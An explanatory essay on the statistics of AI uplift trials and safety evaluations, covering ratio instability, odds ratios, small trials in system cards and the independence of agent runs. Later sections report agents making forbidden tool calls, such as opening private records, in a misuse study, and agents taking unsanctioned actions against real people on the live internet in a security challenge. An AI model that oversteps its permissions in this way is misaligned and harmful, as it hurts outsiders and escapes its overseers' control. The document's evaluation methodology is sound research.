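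Repeating the trial at the same size might not show whether AI helps. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat. If 5% succeed without AI, detecting that difference with 80% power would require about 1,740 people per group, even with a one-sided test.

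## Uplift ratios, thresholds and reporting standards in safety assessments

Safety documents often state uplift as a ratio, the success rate with a model divided by the success rate without it. A ratio suits risk estimates that multiply several quantities, such as the number of people who attempt an attack, the share who succeed and the harm from each success. If a model doubles the share who succeed and changes nothing else, it doubles the expected harm. The assessor can work out this proportional increase without knowing how often real attackers succeed, which no trial can measure.

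A ratio also has a ceiling, because no success rate can exceed 100%. If half of the control group succeeds, the ratio can't be higher than 2. Vaccaro and colleagues gave a ratio of 5 as their example of a worrying effect, but a trial can't reach that threshold if more than 20% of its control group succeeds.

### When few people in the control group succeed

Suppose each group has n people, and a of them succeed with the model and c without it. The ratio is a/c, and its uncertainty is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale:

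standard error of log(a/c) ≈ √(1/a + 1/c − 2/n)

When few people succeed without the model, 1/c is large and dominates the result. The table shows four studies with 100 people per group, all with an observed ratio of 2.

| Successes without | Successes with | 95% interval for the ratio | Ratio with one more or one fewer control success | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.4 to 10.7 | 1.3 or 4.0 | −2.7 to 6.7 points |
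| 5 | 10 | 0.7 to 5.6 | 1.7 or 2.5 | −2.3 to 12.3 points |
| 10 | 20 | 1.0 to 4.1 | 1.8 or 2.2 | 0.2 to 19.8 points |
| 20 | 40 | 1.3 to 3.2 | 1.9 or 2.1 | 7.6 to 32.4 points |

As in the earlier sample-size calculations, when success is rare, the difference between the two groups' success rates is easier to estimate precisely, but their ratio is harder. Adding people only to the group with the model does little to narrow the interval for the ratio. With five successes in the control group, that interval would still run from about 0.9 to 4.7 even if the investigator knew that exactly 10% of people succeed with the model.

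The ratio is also too high on average, because a chance shortfall in control successes raises it more than an equally large surplus lowers it. If the expected number of successes in a control group of 100 people is five, the average ratio is more than a quarter too high, even excluding trials in which no one in the control group succeeds.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, shows how unstable a ratio can be. Ten volunteers with no laboratory experience attempted a routine three-day procedure, five with ChatGPT and the internet and five with the internet alone. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished, a ratio of 3 with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 20. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without, a ratio of 1.3. A laboratory test then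 confirmed the intended product for three people with ChatGPT and two without, a ratio of 1.5.

The pilot recommends choosing tasks that very few people, or none, can complete without AI. This makes an effect easier to detect, but it also means few successes in the control group, which makes the uplift ratio unstable, or undefined if there are none. An assessment that quotes a ratio should therefore also give the number of successes in each group.

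### A ratio of odds and a ratio of accuracies

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on computer-based biology tasks and report that those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). These figures are odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy itself was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with language models, a ratio of about 3.5.

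The two kinds of ratio are close when success is rare and far apart when it is common:

| Accuracy without models | Accuracy with models if the odds ratio is 4.16 | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 18.0% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 51.0% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 80.6% | 1.6 |

At a baseline of 5%, the published interval corresponds to an accuracy ratio between 2.4 and 5.3, which rules out a doubling or less but not a fivefold increase.

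The study had 57 participants. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered the short questions, alternating between the two conditions from task to task. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and worked on longer coding tasks, usually one each, in a single condition. The plan was for one or two people to attempt each of the 206 short questions, so ten people would supply about 394 attempts, nearly all the data. Because those ten alternated between conditions in a fixed pattern, what they learned from a model could carry over to later questions.

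The precision of an estimate for novices in general depends more on the number of participants (ten) than on the number of attempts (394). The paper describes a statistical model for its analysis of participants' written comments, with terms for differences between people and between questions, but it doesn't describe the model used to estimate the odds ratio of 4.16. If the interval leaves out differences in how much people benefit, and these are large enough that one person in six has an odds ratio at least 2.7 times the typical value, then including them for ten participants would widen the interval to about 1.9 to 9.1. That interval would still support the conclusion that models helped, but the size of the benefit would be much less certain.

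Ratios for single benchmarks are even less precise. On a virology test with 60 questions, accuracy was 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, a ratio of 5.4. If the 120 planned attempts were split evenly between the conditions, 5.1% is about three correct answers. One more would have lowered the ratio to about 4, and one fewer raised it to about 8. On one coding task, scores were 77.8% with models and 16.7% without, a ratio of 4.7. These scores are consistent with seven passes among nine people and one among six, which adds up to the 15 people planned for the task. If the task was graded pass or fail, the interval for the ratio runs from 0.8 to 29.

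People with models did better than people without them on seven of the eight benchmarks, and this agreement is better evidence than any single benchmark. The exception was a long task for which everyone received the key scientific paper, so models had less to add.

Zhang and colleagues also found that novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. On the virology test, the experts scored 22.2%. But experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes for questions of that kind, so the extra time may explain some of their lead.

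Repeated measures also affect the descriptive results. The paper reports that 89.6% of participants with model access gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. However, its percentages fit 77 cases with models and 68 without, and only 57 people took part. Some people seem to be counted more than once, so the 89.6% is probably not a share of people.

### Small trials in system cards

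According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how someone might acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI.

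Anthropic uses the internet as the baseline because it is the most accessible alternative to a model. The ratio compares the average scores of two sets of plans, so it measures the quality of the written plans. A plan with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as likely to work.

A trial of this size gives little evidence about whether a ratio is above or below a threshold. Suppose each group has nine people, the plans average 25% without the model and 60% with it, and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points within each group. The ratio is 2.4, and Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a ratio of two averages, gives a 95% interval from 1.4 to 5.6. This is clear evidence of uplift, but it doesn't rule out a ratio above 3, or even above 5. If the observed averages stayed the same, about 70 people per group would bring the upper limit down to 3.

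The ratio also depends on what the rubric includes. If the graders replaced a fifth of the rubric with easy items that everyone gets right, the averages in the example would become 40% and 68%, and the ratio would fall from 2.4 to 1.7 even though the model had helped just as much. A threshold for a ratio of scores therefore makes sense only for a fixed rubric.

Small trials have nevertheless influenced decisions. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift and contributed to the stricter safety level for Claude Opus 4, AI Safety Level 3. The model's May 2025 system card lists the trial alongside expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities, and several tests of virology knowledge. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote Anthropic's description of the stricter measures as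 "precautionary and provisional". This is a reasonable use of a wide interval, because a trial with nine people per group can justify caution but can't show that a model is safe.

Anthropic was still running uplift trials in 2026. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial that counted the critical failures in each participant's protocol. People who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for users of Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for users of the later Opus 4.6. No participant produced a complete protocol.

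Counting failures avoids dividing by a small control score, so the result doesn't depend heavily on one or two control participants. But comparing models this way requires similar participants and similar grading in each trial. Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor by a full failure. The newer model may have been less helpful, but differences between the participants could also produce such a gap. If so, Mythos Preview's lead of 1.3 failures over Opus 4.5 could also be partly luck.

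### Agent runs that count as independent

Safety studies of agents can easily collect thousands of results, but they can still overstate how much independent evidence they have. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether instructions change how often agents misuse tools. It ran six models through 42 scenarios designed to elicit forbidden tool calls (requests an agent sends to other software), such as opening private records. The instructions were neutral, reminded the model about safety or encouraged it to use its tools.

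Each scenario had two wordings and three levels of monitoring, and the researchers ran every combination three times. They compared the instructions in pairs for each model, for a total of 18 comparisons. Correcting for 18 tests lowered the significance threshold from 5% to 0.28%, and 16 comparisons were still significant. With the safety reminder, for example, the share of GPT-5.2's interactions without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73%.

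The test treated all runs as independent, although repeats of the same scenario tend to have the same result. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that this makes their standard errors too small. As a check, they kept only one randomly chosen run per configuration, about 84 runs for each model and type of instruction. Thirteen of the 16 comparisons remained significant, including all six between the neutral instructions and the safety reminder.

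The check seems to have used the ordinary 5% level. At the study's average rates, with 84 runs on each side, exactly 13 of the 16 differences would be significant at that level, but only ten at the stricter level used in the main analysis. The runs in the main analysis may also be less independent than three runs per configuration suggests. The paper's power calculation assumes about 252 runs for each model and type of instruction, but the published p-values fit about 756, which combines the three levels of monitoring. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the paper gives a p-value of 0.007 for the difference between 80% and 74%. The p-value would be about 0.006 with 756 runs and 0.11 with 252. With 756 runs, each combination of scenario and wording counts nine times.

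The main finding is reliable because the safety reminder improved all six models by 15 to 42 points. The smaller differences are doubtful. Keeping only one run in nine also wastes data, and averaging the repeats of each scenario would avoid this.

Dependence between repeated runs matters more for the study's negative result. Blocking forbidden calls did not measurably reduce how often models attempted them, and no model's rate changed by more than 4.5 points. The researchers estimate the minimum detectable effect at 10 to 13 points and say they can't rule out a smaller deterrent. If the correlation between repeats is 0.5, the design effect for three runs is 2, and the minimum detectable effect rises to 14 to 18 points.

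Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet, with 19 such actions in total. Actions within a run are not independent, because an agent that has taken one such action may continue, so the rate to report is the share of runs, ten in 122 or 8%, with a 95% interval from roughly 4% to 14%.

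That rate does not describe any single model, since 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. An investigator could look for the cause of such behavior by replaying the challenge with one detail changed, but many replays are needed if the behavior is rare. Detecting a fall from 8% to 4% with 80% power takes about 550 runs per condition. If the replays start from a situation in which the agent oversteps half the time, detecting a fall to 25% takes about 55 runs per condition.

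### The argument against calculating power

The Los Alamos researchers object to formal hypothesis tests partly because participants vary so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because success in a laboratory is hard to measure. They also expect most uplift studies to be too small to have meaningful statistical power. In their view, a good study records the number and kind of mistakes at each stage, and gives observations of how people use the AI as much weight as the quantitative data.

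Small studies are good at finding common problems. If a difficulty affects 30% of people, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five volunteers will run into it. An observer can then see what went wrong and perhaps suggest a safeguard, without knowing exactly how common the problem is. In the pilot, for example, volunteers found the model's long answers slow to read. If a problem affects 5% of people, though, the chance of seeing it among five volunteers is only 23%.

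Variation between people is a weaker reason to disregard statistical power, because a power calculation can show how many more participants the study needs to offset the larger standard error. Comparing types of users, as the researchers hope to do, takes more participants than measuring the average effect. The researchers accept this and note that a varied group of participants may require a sample too large to be feasible.

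They suggest a rule for choosing sample size that is close to a power calculation, in which the number of people with AI should be about the inverse of the probability that a real attacker would give up after a failure. For a very persistent attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people, so that the study can detect a success that happens about 1% of the time. With 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such success is 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 people.

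*STREAM (ChemBio)*, which appeared four months before the pilot, takes a middle position. Its formal requirements cover benchmarks. A report should state how many times the developer ran each benchmark, how uncertain the score is, and which results would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full compliance, the report should also say when the developer set those thresholds.

STREAM's advice on uplift studies is provisional and based on interviews with people who have run them. It doesn't set a minimum sample size or level of power. It accepts that cost may force a study to be small and that a small study can still be valuable, but it says the report should make clear what the study has enough power to show. This answers much of the objection raised in the pilot, because the report of a descriptive study can meet the requirement by stating that the study can't estimate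 the size of the uplift.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) doesn't discuss the pilot, but it sets a much higher standard. It recommends that investigators calculate the sample size in advance at a significance level of 0.5% or stricter, and that they plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations if they have no earlier results. The next table gives the total number of participants needed for two equal groups and 80% power.

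| Effect to detect | At the 5% level | At the 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 standard deviations | about 200 | about 330 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | about 350 | about 590 |

The median trial that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had 110 participants, so most existing studies would fall well short of the sample sizes in the guidelines. According to the guidelines, testing whether the effect differs between types of people takes about four times as many participants as testing the average effect. At the 0.5% significance level, that means more than 1,300 people for an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. The guidelines acknowledge that some teams will find the requirements demanding and that no one has yet tested whether following them improves studies.

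The two sides are closer on how to report results. The guidelines advise against sorting findings into significant and nonsignificant, and recommend describing evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong. They also recommend reporting exact p-values, effect sizes in the original units and confidence intervals, and collecting chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to explain how an effect came about. The two sides mainly disagree about whether description can replace a planned sample size, which it can't if an assessment then quotes a ratio or compares it with a threshold.

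The pilot also recommends dividing a task into segments that everyone can attempt, including people who failed the previous one, which would give a study more power. In the pilot, only four of the ten volunteers reached the third day on their first attempt, three with ChatGPT and one without. All four succeeded, so their results provide almost no evidence about whether ChatGPT helps with that day's work. The comparison is also no longer randomized, because it includes only people who got through the first two days.

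If each of the first two stages stops half of the participants, only 25 of 100 people reach the third. Giving everyone working material at the start of each stage would let all 100 attempt the third, which would halve the standard error there and keep the randomized groups intact. However, the study would no longer measure how many people could finish the whole task without the organizers' help. An investigator could measure both whole-task completion and performance at each stage by letting people work until they fail, recording that result, and then supplying what they need for the next stage.

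The Los Alamos researchers expect studies like theirs to take weeks or months, too long to repeat for every new model. They propose running one or a few large experiments, perhaps through a consortium, to find out where AI helps people, and then using automated tests to check later models on those points. Whoever runs the experiments would still need a power calculation to decide how many people to recruit.
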